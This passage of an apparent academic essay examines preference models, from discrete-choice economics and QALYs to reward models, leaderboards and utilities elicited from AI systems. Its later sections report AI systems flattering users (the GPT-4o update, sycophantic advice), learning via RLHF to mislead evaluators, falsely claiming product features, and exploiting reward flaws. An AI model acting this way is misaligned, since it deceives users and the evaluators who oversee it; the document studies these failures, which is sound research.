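Members of group 2 make the same trade-offs as members of group 1 but may choose less consistently, so it would be a mistake to conclude that they care half as much about quality. Group 3 trades quality against money differently.

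In 1993, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere described a way to separate these cases. They fit the model to each group separately, then to both groups together, with shared weights and one extra number that multiplies all the weights for the second group. If the joint fit is nearly as good, the groups differ only in scale. For groups 1 and 2, a factor of 0.5 makes the joint fit as good as the separate fits. For groups 1 and 3, no single factor works. The method identifies only the ratio of the two noise levels, because one of them has to serve as the unit.

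The same question arises between individuals. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* describes a dispute over whether people in choice experiments differ in tastes or some of them just choose more randomly, and it combines both explanations in one model. Davis, Burton and Kragt cite Hess and Rose's warning that the two explanations may remain hard to separate even in such a model. The annotator multipliers described earlier are ambiguous in the same way, because a low multiplier can belong to someone who clicks carelessly or to someone who cares little about any of the differences.

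HelpSteer3 shows why a reward-model developer often can't run Swait and Louviere's test. The test needs both groups to judge the same trade-offs, but the two companies whose verdicts differed in strength labelled different kinds of prompts. If both companies had labelled the same few hundred pairs, the developer could have checked whether one company's gaps were a constant multiple of the other's.

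### Scales anchored at death and full health

Preference scores in health economics also lack a fixed zero and unit, but health economists often prefer not to measure health in dollars. Instead, they set being dead at 0 and a year in full health at 1. A year in a state valued at 0.7 counts as 0.7 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which health agencies use to compare treatments for different diseases.

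One way to build the scale is to ask people to choose between pairs of described health states, with death as one of the options, and to fit a Bradley-Terry model. Suppose the scores are 3.0 for full health, 1.8 for life with chronic pain and −1.0 for death. The value of life with chronic pain is its distance from death divided by the distance from death to full health:

(1.8 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 0.7

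Adding 5 to every score or halving every score leaves the result at 0.7. A state that scores −2.0 gets a value of −0.25, which means people consider it worse than death. Two anchors fix both the zero and the unit, as the two thresholds did in Fang and colleagues' method.

The anchors work only if people's choices determine where they fall on the scale. Some respondents never choose death over any state, however bad. For them, the best-fitting gap between death and every other state is infinite, for the same reason that an unbeaten answer has no finite score. Researchers therefore also use questions about length of life. In the time trade-off method, someone who is indifferent between ten years with chronic pain and seven years in full health gives life with chronic pain a value of 0.7.

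A reward model could have anchors too if, for each prompt, annotators compared the assistant's answers with a blank reply, set at 0, and an expert's answer, set at 1. This would give every prompt a zero and a unit, but it would also treat the step from a blank reply to an expert's answer as equally important for a pasta recipe and a drug interaction. Health economists make a similar assumption when they count a year in full health as 1 for everyone. They adopted it openly as a convention, which people can dispute.

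### From choices to consumer surplus

Economists also use these models to put a value on a whole set of options. The theory goes back to Rosen and Small (1981), in *Applied Welfare Economics with Discrete Choice Models*, which set out to supply general tools for judging government programmes when people choose between distinct alternatives. For the logit model, which is Bradley-Terry extended to any number of options, the result is the log-sum:

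expected consumer surplus = (1/λ) log Σ exp(V_j) + a constant

V_j is the fitted utility of option j, without the noise. λ is the marginal utility of income, or how much utility an extra dollar brings, and it equals the absolute value of the price weight. The logarithm of the sum is the average utility of the option a person chooses, apart from a constant. Dividing by λ converts it to dollars. The constant cancels when economists compare two policies.

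Suppose a train has a utility of 1, a bus has a utility of 0, and the price weight is −0.2 per dollar. The log-sum is log(e + 1), or 1.31. Raising the bus's utility by 0.8 increases the log-sum to 1.60. Dividing that increase by 0.2 gives an average gain of $1.42 per trip. The improvement is worth $4 to someone who would take the bus either way, but only 27% of people took the bus before the improvement and 45% take it afterward, so the average gain is $4 multiplied by a share between those two.

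The dollar figure depends on strong assumptions. Jara-Diaz and Videla (1989) point out that the 1981 measure assumes that spending on the good is a negligible part of income and that the value of an extra dollar doesn't depend on the characteristics of the options. Similarly, *Applied Welfare Economics with Discrete Choice Models in the Presence of Income Effects* finds that the measure applies only where changes in income don't affect demand and an extra dollar is worth the same whichever option a person picks. These assumptions are reasonable for a bus fare but much less so for a house, because a buyer who has just spent most of their money values the remaining dollars more highly.

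The log-sum also assumes that noise is a real benefit. The noise stands for reasons the researcher can't observe, such as a bus stop outside someone's door, and people gain from having more options because one of them may suit them unusually well. If a city has a single bus line and adds an exact duplicate, the log-sum rises by log 2, worth $3.47 per trip in this example, but nobody gains that much from a second identical bus. The error again comes from the independence axiom, which treats the duplicate as a fresh draw of noise.

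Researchers in reward modelling usually treat noise in comparisons as annotator error, not as a sign of unobserved reasons for the choice. If an annotator prefers an answer because they misread it, their choice isn't evidence that the answer has a hidden benefit. The same fitted curve can therefore support different conclusions about value, depending on whether its randomness represents mistakes or unobserved reasons.

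A log-sum also appears in RLHF itself. With a KL penalty of strength β, the highest value that training can reach on a prompt is

β log Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

This resembles the formula for consumer surplus, with β in place of 1/λ. The value of λ comes from how people react to prices, whereas a developer chooses β to control how far the assistant drifts. The result has the same units and arbitrary zero as the scores.

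### Chatbot leaderboards

Leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena (also known as LMArena) have some of the advantages of a choice experiment. A visitor types a prompt, sees two answers from unnamed chatbots and votes for one. The site then fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes.

On the leaderboard that Sun and Shen described, each possible pair of models had about 200 votes on average, enough to check whether the scores predict how two particular models fare against each other. Sampling error in a model's score is only about 5 points on the Elo scale, where a model with a 100-point lead is predicted to win 64% of the time. Hardly any answer in a reward model's training data has a score nearly this precise.

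A model's lead on a leaderboard still doesn't show how much voters care about the difference. The zero point is also a convention, which a leaderboard can set by giving one chosen model a fixed rating.

A leaderboard score is an average over the prompts that visitors happen to submit. Suppose chatbot A beats chatbot B on 70% of coding prompts and 40% of everyday ones. If 30% of prompts are about coding, A wins 49% of the votes and ranks below B. If half are about coding, A wins 55% and ranks above B, even though neither chatbot has changed. A reward model avoids this problem because it scores each answer given its prompt, but averaging its scores across prompts brings the problem back.

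Voters on the site mostly judge answers to their own questions, so they are better placed than hired annotators to know what they wanted. But they are volunteers, and the site pools all their votes. If coders prefer A and everyone else prefers B, the ranking depends on who visits.

In 2024 the leaderboard's operators began to adjust for style by adding terms for features such as the difference in length between the two answers. The fit then has

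log odds of A winning = score of A − score of B + γ × (length of A's answer − length of B's)

If A wins 60% of its votes against B overall but only 52% when the answers are equally long, adjusting for length reduces the gap between their Bradley-Terry scores from 0.41 to 0.08. The adjustment relies on answers differing in length for reasons unrelated to quality. When an answer is longer because it covers more of the question, the adjustment also removes some of the credit it deserves.

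### Utilities fitted to an AI system's own choices

Researchers have also surveyed AI systems instead of people. The largest such study, *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025), gave 23 language models pairs of described outcomes and asked which each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The 500 outcomes included "You receive a kayak", a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid striking the Earth. The researchers asked each question several times with the options in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

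They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome a normally distributed utility with its own mean and variance. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about them all, so an algorithm selected pairs in rounds. It started with random pairs, fitted the model, and then mainly chose pairs whose outcomes had similar fitted means and few comparisons so far. This resembles a choice experiment much more than a reward-model dataset, because the list of outcomes is fixed, chains of comparisons link them, and all the utilities share one zero and one unit.

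Larger models made more consistent choices. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% that coin flips would produce. But a coarse scale can also produce a low rate. A system that sorted outcomes into five equal tiers, from terrible to excellent, and flipped a coin within each tier would produce cycles in 1% of randomly chosen triples. Stronger evidence comes from held-out comparisons, which the fitted utilities predicted more accurately as models got larger.

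Mazeika and colleagues also included gambles between outcomes and checked whether a gamble's fitted utility matched the average utility of its possible results. The match was closer in larger models. This test helps show whether the sizes of the gaps between utilities are meaningful, because a scale that ranks outcomes correctly but spaces them arbitrarily would usually fail it. Reward-model developers can't run this test with ordinary labels.

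To turn the scale into something interpretable, they used quantities in much the way that economists use prices. They fitted a curve to the utility of N units of a good X,

U_X(N) = a_X log N + b_X

and calculated how many units of one good matched a given number of another. GPT-4o, by this measure, traded roughly 10 lives in the United States for one in Japan. Doubling the noise halves both a and b and leaves the exchange rate unchanged, as with willingness to pay.

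A small slope distorts exchange rates of this kind even more than a small price weight distorts estimates in money. Suppose two goods have the same slope a and their intercepts differ by 2.3. If a is 1, one unit of the better good is worth 10 of the other. If a is 0.5, it is worth 100. A model that reacts only weakly to the number of lives in the question will therefore appear to value some lives at extreme multiples of others, and such a result is better evidence of which lives the model values more than of how much more it values them.

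A fitted 50% can also mean either that two outcomes matter equally to the model or that their content didn't affect its answers, as with human non-attitudes. For example, a model that always answers "A" will choose each outcome half the time when researchers swap the order, and the fit will show indifference.

### Comparing stated topics with behaviour

One way to address doubts about questionnaires is to check whether a system acts on what it reports. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) describes a test of this with three Claude models. The researchers first asked the models open questions about what they would like to discuss, using three wordings 100 times each, and picked out the most frequent themes. The models then explored a virtual building with four rooms of 20 letters each. The letters in one room were about the model's favourite themes, and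 those in the other rooms contained coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model.

Each model had 10 sessions in each of three conditions. In free exploration, entry cost nothing. In the cost condition, the model started with 200 coins, and entry cost 20 coins for the favourite room and 2 for the criticism room. In the reward condition, the model earned 2 coins for entering the favourite room and 20 for entering the criticism room. The table shows the shares of letters read in those two rooms, calculated from average counts where the paper doesn't give a percentage.

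| Model | Room | Free | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Favourite themes | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| | Criticism | 19% | 24% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Favourite themes | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| | Criticism | 13% | 26% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Favourite themes | 26% | 27% | 19% |
| | Criticism | 24% | 23% | 49% |

When entry was free, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 read more on the themes they had named, while Sonnet 3.7 read roughly as much on its themes as it would have by choosing rooms at random. This is reasonable evidence that the stated themes predict behaviour in a different task for two of the three models.

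The coins are much less informative because they had no stated use, so there was no reason to save them. A price weight works as a unit in a choice experiment because people have other uses for their money. A single payment of 20 coins also gave access to all 20 letters, and the starting balance covered ten such payments. These facts weaken Tagliabue and Dung's argument that a tenfold difference in price should have driven the choice of the favourite room towards zero, so that a share of about 25% still shows a strong preference. Some sessions consisted largely of entering and leaving the criticism room to collect coins without reading anything, a possibility the researchers acknowledge as a limitation of the design.

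Their second experiment tested whether irrelevant changes to the prompt alter self-reports. The three Claude models and Hermes 3.1, an open model, answered a 42-item questionnaire about autonomy, purpose and other aspects of psychological wellbeing, on which totals can range from 42 to 294. Opus 4's totals were highly repeatable under a given wording, with a standard deviation of less than 5, but asking it to put its reply in a code block raised its average from 178 to 204. Reading an unrelated dialogue first raised Sonnet 3.7's average from 210 to 253.

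### How much belongs to the instrument

Studies of AI preferences have reached conflicting conclusions. Mazeika and colleagues found that models had coherent preferences, which became more coherent with scale, while Mikaelson and others (2025) found coherent preferences in only 10.4% of the model-category combinations they tested. The studies used different models, outcomes and question formats, any of which could explain the disagreement.

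Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, held the models and outcomes fixed and changed only the format, or instrument. The experiment covered 15 outcomes that concern an AI system's own situation, such as shutdown, loss of memory, repetitive work and human oversight. Eight models faced every outcome through five instruments, five times each, for a total of 11,400 scored responses:

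- a forced choice between two described states, copied from Mazeika and colleagues
- a prediction of the model's own forthcoming choice
- a ramp with numbers, in which the model collects points while the stated intensity of an outcome increases until it stops
- the same kind of ramp with intensities described in words
- a direct question about the rate at which one outcome trades against another

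Hung standardised the scores and divided their variance into parts. Differences between models' profiles that stayed the same across instruments had a variance of 0.028. Differences that changed with the instrument had a variance of 0.196, which is 87.6% of the two combined. In simulations with no instrument effect, this share was below 36.5% in 95% of runs, so unequal precision among the instruments doesn't explain the result.

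Instruments agreed when they were similar. Across outcomes, the forced choice correlated at 0.99 with the self-prediction, and the two ramps correlated at 0.86 with each other. The forced choice correlated at 0.01 with the numerical ramp and −0.29 with the verbal one. Each correlation is based on 15 outcomes, so the value of 0.01 has a margin of error of about 0.5, but even a correlation of 0.5 would be poor agreement for two measures of the same thing.

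This helps reconcile the earlier findings. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o's utilities hardly changed when they translated the questions, rephrased them or relabelled the options. All of those variants were still forced choices, and Hung's results suggest that agreement within one format doesn't carry over to other formats.

Hung estimates that a study with one instrument and one repeat would capture a model's distinctive profile with a reliability of only 0.051, and that reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments. These figures cover only the differences between models and exclude the ordering of outcomes that the models share, which had a larger variance (0.188). If the aim is to learn how one model orders the outcomes, including the shared ordering, the same variance components give a reliability of about 0.21 for one instrument, which is still low but four times the published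 figure, and about 0.65 for five instruments with five repeats.

The study's exact numbers are uncertain for other reasons too. The main analysis covers five models, because Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 3.1 gave too few usable answers. Gemini stayed in, although it gave an exchange rate of exactly zero 96% of the time. The two negative correlations both involve the verbal ramp, part of which Hung had to write, and Hung can't completely rule out that its scores are reversed. The instruments may also measure different things, since preferring one state to another isn't the same as giving up points to avoid it. But the headline share stayed between 81% and 93% whichever single instrument was left out, so the broad conclusion doesn't depend on one faulty format.

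The choice of outcomes also matters, because almost any instrument should detect the large differences in a list that runs from a kayak to an asteroid strike. Hung's 15 outcomes are more alike, so the format can affect their order more. Even so, the models differed consistently in how much they favoured one of them, human oversight, with a reliability of 0.89 across the five instruments.

### Why an AI system's utilities aren't its reward-model scores

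Reward-model scores and the utilities in *Utility Engineering* are both random utility scales fitted to pairwise choices. Reward models are fitted to annotators' choices between answers, while the utilities are fitted to a trained system's choices between descriptions of the world, and the sources of noise also differ. Mazeika and colleagues warn against conflating a reward model with a language model's own values.

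DPO may seem to close this gap, because it defines an implicit score from the trained policy's own probabilities. The algebra shows how far the connection goes. Let A and B be the two permitted replies to a forced-choice question. Rearranging the DPO formula gives

log(π(A)/π(B)) = log(π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)) + (r(A) − r(B))/β

An elicitation study measures the left side, which comes from what the starting model would have chosen and from the implicit score gap divided by β. The table uses β = 0.1.

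| Starting model's chance of A | Implicit score gap, A minus B | Predicted share of annotators preferring A | Trained assistant's chance of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3 | 57% | 95% |
| 88% | 0 | 50% | 88% |
| 88% | −0.1 | 48% | 73% |

In the first row, a slight preference among annotators becomes a near-certain choice by the assistant. In the last row, the implicit score is higher for B, but the assistant still mostly chooses A because the model it started from favoured A. An elicited utility scale could match the score only if the starting model were equally likely to choose any of the outcomes, and even then the units would differ.

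Annotators compare answers to users' requests, and few if any have judged whether an assistant should reply "A" or "B" when asked to choose between a kayak and a carbon tax. The implicit score for such a reply is therefore extrapolated from comparisons of answers to other kinds of requests.

It is unclear how much each source contributes in real systems. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models from different developers had increasingly similar utilities, and they suggest that overlapping pre-training data is the reason. In Hung's study, the profiles of Llama 3.1 and Hermes 3.1, which are built on the same base model, had a correlation of only 0.05. This is weak evidence that later training is the main influence, because only 37% of Hermes's responses were usable and its profile may be mostly noise.

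## When a preference score can stand for welfare

Economists who put a dollar value on a better bus service treat a fitted preference scale as a measure of welfare. They assume that passengers choose for themselves, know what a bus ride is like and are the main people affected. We need similar assumptions to conclude from a higher reward-model score that an answer leaves someone better off, and many of them are harder to defend for conversations than for bus rides.

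### The steps from score to welfare

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether to leave a steady job and open a café. One answer praises the plan, and another points out that rent would take half the expected revenue. A reward model scores the praise higher. Concluding that the praise is better for this person requires five assumptions.

| Assumption | How it could fail here |
|---|---|
| The annotator's choice reflects the user's preference | The annotator enjoys reading the praise, but the user wanted criticism |
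| The preference is informed and would survive seeing the consequences | The user likes the praise until the café runs out of money |
| Satisfying the preference makes the user better off | The user knows the risks and wants encouragement only to carry out a parent's wish |
| Gains to different people can be compared | The praise pleases most users slightly and costs a few of them their savings |
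| The score counts effects on others | The user's children depend on the steady income |

As the distortion bounds showed, preference comparisons alone can't support the assumption about comparing welfare between people. How plausible the other assumptions are depends partly on what welfare is.

### Three accounts of welfare

Philosophers usually divide theories of welfare into three groups. On preference-satisfaction accounts, people's lives go better when they get more of what they want. On experience accounts, such as hedonism, only how life feels to the person matters. On objective-list accounts, some things, such as knowledge, health and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

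The score seems closest to the first account, but even there the connection is indirect. The would-be café owner mainly wants a café that survives, and a preference for one answer over another is different and much smaller. Many versions of the account also count only the preferences a person would have with full information, which a quick comparison may not reveal.

On an experience account of welfare, praise might give the user one pleasant evening followed by two years of worry, and the annotator's choice reflects the evening at most. On an objective-list account, understanding their own finances could be good for the user even if they dislike the answer and ignore it, a benefit that no number of preference labels would show.

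For many prompts, the choice of welfare account hardly matters. A correct bug fix gives users what they want, saves them frustration and may teach them something. The accounts give different results when people like an answer for reasons that don't serve them.

People can also have preferences about their own preferences. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* cites the economist Albert Hirschman's 1984 work on this as a reason to think preferences may be unmeasurable. Someone might enjoy flattery and wish they didn't. Asking them which of two answers they prefer would probably record the enjoyment, while asking what kind of assistant they want might record the wish.

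### Choice without self-interest

In "Rational Fools" (1977), the economist Amartya Sen distinguished two ways that concern for others can influence a choice. In sympathy, another person's suffering makes you feel worse, so helping them also helps you. In commitment, you act because you think it is right, even if this leaves you worse off. Sympathy is compatible with inferring people's welfare from their choices, but commitment isn't, because it can lead people to knowingly choose what is worse for them.

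Annotators' choices have little to do with their own welfare, since they seldom face the consequences. When an annotator finds an answer charming but marks it down for being false, as the instructions require, the choice is closer to what Sen calls commitment, acting for reasons other than one's own welfare, than to a shopper's choice of a coat.

In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Hausman defines a preference as a comparison of options that takes into account everything the person thinks relevant, including duties and other people's interests. Satisfying a preference therefore doesn't necessarily benefit the person who has it. Hausman argues that preferences can still be good evidence of welfare when people are concerned with their own benefit and judge it well. The table shows how these two conditions apply to several kinds of choice.

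| Who chooses | Concerned with their own benefit? | Good judge of it? |
|---|---|---|
| A regular bus passenger | Mostly | Usually |
| A user comparing fixes for their own code | Mostly | Yes, once they have run the code |
| A user comparing advice about their own quarrel | Mostly | Doubtful, since they are a party to it |
| A hired annotator reading a stranger's prompt | No | Has to guess at the stranger's situation |

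The annotator's label is closer to expert testimony about what would help someone else than to a preference, so it is weak evidence when the right answer depends on the user's circumstances. But the annotator has no personal stake in hearing that the user was right, which can be an advantage over asking the user.

### Whether a utility function measures welfare

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem builds a utility scale from choices between gambles. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi used it to support utilitarianism, the view that ranks outcomes by total welfare. He assumed that each person's preferences and society's preferences satisfy the theorem's conditions, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. He proved that society must then rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

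Sen objected that these utilities needn't measure welfare, and John Weymark developed the objection in 1991. Under the theorem, the average value of some function ranks gambles as the person does, but gaps in that function needn't be proportional to gaps in welfare. Suppose three outcomes would give a cautious person welfare of 0, 25 and 100, and the person is indifferent between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the other two. The middle outcome's utility must then be halfway between the others, so the three utilities could be 0, 5 and 10. The two steps up are equal in utility, even though the second adds three times as much welfare as the first.

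A defender of Harsanyi can reply that this example assumes we could know amounts of welfare without looking at how people weigh risks. If we can't, a scale based on choices between gambles may be the best way to define "how much better".

The objection also applies to reward models, and the reply is much weaker there. Let s(A) be exp(r(A)), where r(A) is the score of answer A. The Bradley-Terry formula is then

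P(A over B) = s(A)/(s(A) + s(B))

Exponentiating scores r of 0, 1 and 2 gives strengths s of 1, 2.7 and 7.4. The two scales predict the same choices, but the scores are evenly spaced, while the second step in strength is 2.7 times the first. The random utility model gives no reason to prefer either scale, because adding noise to r has the same effect on choices as multiplying s by noise.

Whether we measure welfare by score or by strength (the exponential of the score) can change which assistant looks better. Suppose one assistant's answers always score 1.1, while another's score 0 half the time and 2 the other half. The first has the higher average score (1.1 against 1.0), but the second has the higher average strength (4.2 against 3.0).

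People choosing between gambles must at least weigh a possible gain against a possible loss, which people comparing two answers don't have to do. Without outside evidence, there is therefore little reason to read the gaps between reward-model scores as amounts of welfare. The order of the scores could still match the order of welfare.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it on April 28.

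OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy.

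Before the release, automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to go by the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's account gives no figures and doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes. The ratings came from people judging answers to their own prompts, as votes on a chatbot leaderboard do. OpenAI doesn't describe its primary signal in detail, but that signal seems to have rewarded flattery less than the users' ratings did. Training on data closer to what users like can therefore make the score a worse guide to what is good for them.

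OpenAI gave two explanations for GPT‑4o's sycophancy. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted the company as saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that a single default personality can't suit everyone when 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. Letting people choose a personality could help with differences in taste, but it wouldn't help much with short-term feedback, because someone who enjoys flattery could choose a flattering personality.

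### Advice about personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments on how such answers affect people, with 2,405 participants in the United States. It appeared as a preprint in October 2025 and in *Science* in March 2026.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in a dilemma from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's voters had decided that the original posters were in the wrong. Participants then read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the voters. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives in a live chat with an AI system instructed either to take their side or not to. The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic replies on seven-point scales.

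| | Imagined dilemma, varying the tone | Imagined dilemma, varying the stated source | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

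Making the reply warmer or more machine-like didn't change the effect on people's judgements. Neither did telling them a person had written it, though they rated replies higher when they believed this. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% apologised or admitted fault after critical replies and 50% after sycophantic ones.

A developer who trained on these quality ratings would therefore reward replies that made people less willing to apologise. It is harder to say whether this made participants worse off. In the imagined dilemmas, outside voters had judged the person to be in the wrong, but nobody outside judged the real conflicts, and some participants may have been right to feel wronged. The researchers also measured people's intentions just after the chat, not what happened to the relationships later.

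The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic, rather than flattery making them less so. People were clearly less apologetic after flattery than after criticism, but the experiments can't show how much either reply changed their willingness to apologize compared with no advice.

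The problem occurs even in models that researchers haven't told to flatter. Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 widely used models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which voters had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases. The paper's headline figure, that AI affirms users 49% more often than people do, appears to be an average of percentage-point differences across three sets of prompts. It can't be an ordinary relative increase, since the human rate on these posts was zero.

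### Wrong answers that look right

With personal advice, people can disagree about which answer was better. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) avoids this difficulty by using programming problems and questions about a text, where researchers could check the answers automatically. Experts recruited from universities and the freelancing site Upwork judged whether the answers a model gave before and after RLHF were correct.

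The paper reports that training made the model better at misleading the evaluators. The researchers checked whether approval rose more than correctness and whether evaluators made more mistakes. One measure was the false positive rate, which is how often people accept a wrong answer. The researchers calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Otherwise, the rate could have risen just because the trained model was failing on harder questions, where mistakes are difficult to spot.

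These were 2024 models, and newer ones make fewer mistakes on such tasks. But the problem can arise even when people's preferences are sensible. Everyone involved wanted correct answers, and on any plausible account of welfare, a program that doesn't work does its user little good. The evaluators were mistaken about which answer was correct.

### Asking after the consequences

If people judge answers badly because they can't foresee the results, developers could ask them to rate the answers after seeing the results. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a shopping assistant that has access to each product's features when the customer doesn't.

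A simplified version shows why the timing of feedback matters. Suppose a television is worth 1 to a customer if it meets their needs and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. The true chance that the television meets their needs is 10%. If the assistant is honest, the customer buys nothing and gets 0. If the assistant exaggerates, the customer may think the chance is 90% and buy the television, expecting an average value of 0.8 but getting −0.8 on average. Feedback given straight after the conversation favours exaggeration, because it depends on the customer's expectations, which the assistant can raise. If the customer instead gives feedback after the television arrives, honesty does better, because the assistant can't change how well the television meets the customer's needs.

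Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, so Liang and colleagues simulated them. A language model played the customer, made a decision and saw a simulated outcome before comparing two conversations. They trained one assistant on these comparisons and another on comparisons made before the simulated customer saw any outcome. In the main experiments, training on the immediate feedback raised satisfaction ratings, while the value of customers' decisions fell below zero. In one example, the assistant trained on immediate feedback claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

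The researchers then recruited 200 people, assigned half to each assistant, and gave each person a requirement to meet. Participants rated their assistant after deciding what to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement and had the option to return it. All participants then rated the assistant again.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated outcomes |
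|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings differ by much less than their margin of error of about 0.3, so a developer who looked only at them couldn't have told the assistants apart. On average, customers of the first assistant did slightly worse than if they had bought nothing, although the study is too small to be sure of this.

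This is good evidence that immediate approval can hide a large difference in results. But the problem is especially severe in this setting because the customer can't check the assistant's claims. An AI system produced the training labels for both assistants, so the study doesn't show how badly ordinary human feedback would have done. The study also used a simple measure of value, based on whether a product met an assigned requirement and at what price.

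The result of buying a television is easier to simulate than the result of changing careers. Liang and colleagues argue that collecting feedback after simulated outcomes works even if the simulator makes mistakes, because the assistant can't influence a simulation that doesn't depend on what it said. This removes a reason to deceive, but the simulator's mistakes still affect the feedback. If the simulator overestimates how often cafés succeed, the feedback will favour encouraging people to open them.

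### When training on a score improves welfare

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives conditions under which RLHF can't make things worse. In this economic model, each answer to a prompt has a probability q of being acceptable, meaning safe and good enough for its purpose. Gans proves that training with a KL penalty never lowers welfare if three conditions hold:

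- the score equals q
- the standard for what counts as acceptable stays fixed
- welfare never falls as q rises

The proof relies on the factor exp(q/β) in the formula for the best policy. This factor grows with q, so training moves probability from less acceptable answers to more acceptable ones, and the chance of getting an answer above any given level of q can't fall.

The same argument works under a weaker condition, that on every prompt an answer with a higher q never gets a lower score. This guarantee holds despite the missing zero, the varying unit and the arbitrary spacing, though they still affect how much welfare improves.

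Real reward models sometimes get the order wrong. Gans illustrates the possible consequences with a score that is 60% acceptability and 40% some irrelevant feature that annotators happened to reward.

| Answer | Starting probability | Acceptability | Irrelevant feature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The starting model's average acceptability is 0.743. As β approaches zero, the trained model gives answer 3 every time and the average falls to 0.4. Gans uses the example to show that strong optimisation can exploit a flaw that rarely matters at first. Calculating the results for other values of β makes moderate training look better.

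| β | Share of answer 3 | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.82 |
| 0.04 | 6% | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.55 |

Training leaves the model worse than it started only when β is below about 0.008, so a perfect order is sufficient for improvement but not necessary. When the order is imperfect, the result depends on how hard the developer optimises, which is the overoptimisation problem again.

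The condition that the standard be fixed is also hard to meet, because people want different things from the same prompt. Suppose a warm answer rates 0.9 for warmth and 0.3 for candour, a candid answer rates 0.3 for warmth and 0.9 for candour, and the starting model gives each half the time. A developer trains the model on a score that weights warmth at 0.6 and candour at 0.4, with β = 0.05. After training, the model gives the warm answer 92% of the time. For someone who cares only about candour, the average value of an answer falls from 0.60 to 0.35.

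Gans proves that if users' weights vary in this way and training is strong enough, a system that first learns the user's weights and then picks the best answer does better on average. The comparison favours this system, which Gans calls idealised, because it has the user's exact weights and can search every possible answer. Real systems have to estimate the weights and can sample only a few answers.

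The remaining condition, that welfare never falls as acceptability rises, is the hardest to test and matters most philosophically. If "acceptable" means that the user approves of the answer, the experiments on personal conflicts give reason to doubt the condition. If it means that the answer is good for the user, the condition is nearly true by definition, but annotators' choices may not reflect acceptability in that sense.

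### Preferences or norms as the target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target because they leave out much of what people value and their reasons for valuing it. They propose that AI systems should instead follow norms suited to their social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should agree on those norms.

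Professions already judge advice partly by norms, not only by client satisfaction. A good accountant tells a client that the rent is too high even if the client would rather not hear it. Norms can also rule out some answers altogether, whereas under a score, enough charm can make up for a false statement.

Defenders of preferences can reasonably reply that choices are observable, while the content of a role is open to dispute, and that whoever writes the norms gains power over everyone who uses the system. Respecting people's judgement about their own lives also has value, even when they sometimes judge badly. Many of the failures above involve uninformed or hasty preferences, which better information and later feedback could remedy. The shopping experiment supports this, because people's second ratings clearly distinguished between the two assistants.

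But better information doesn't always lead to better choices. Gans cites a study by Agarwal and others (2023) in which radiologists saw well-calibrated probabilities from an AI system but often overrode its confident predictions with less accurate judgements of their own. Agarwal and others recommended giving many cases either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

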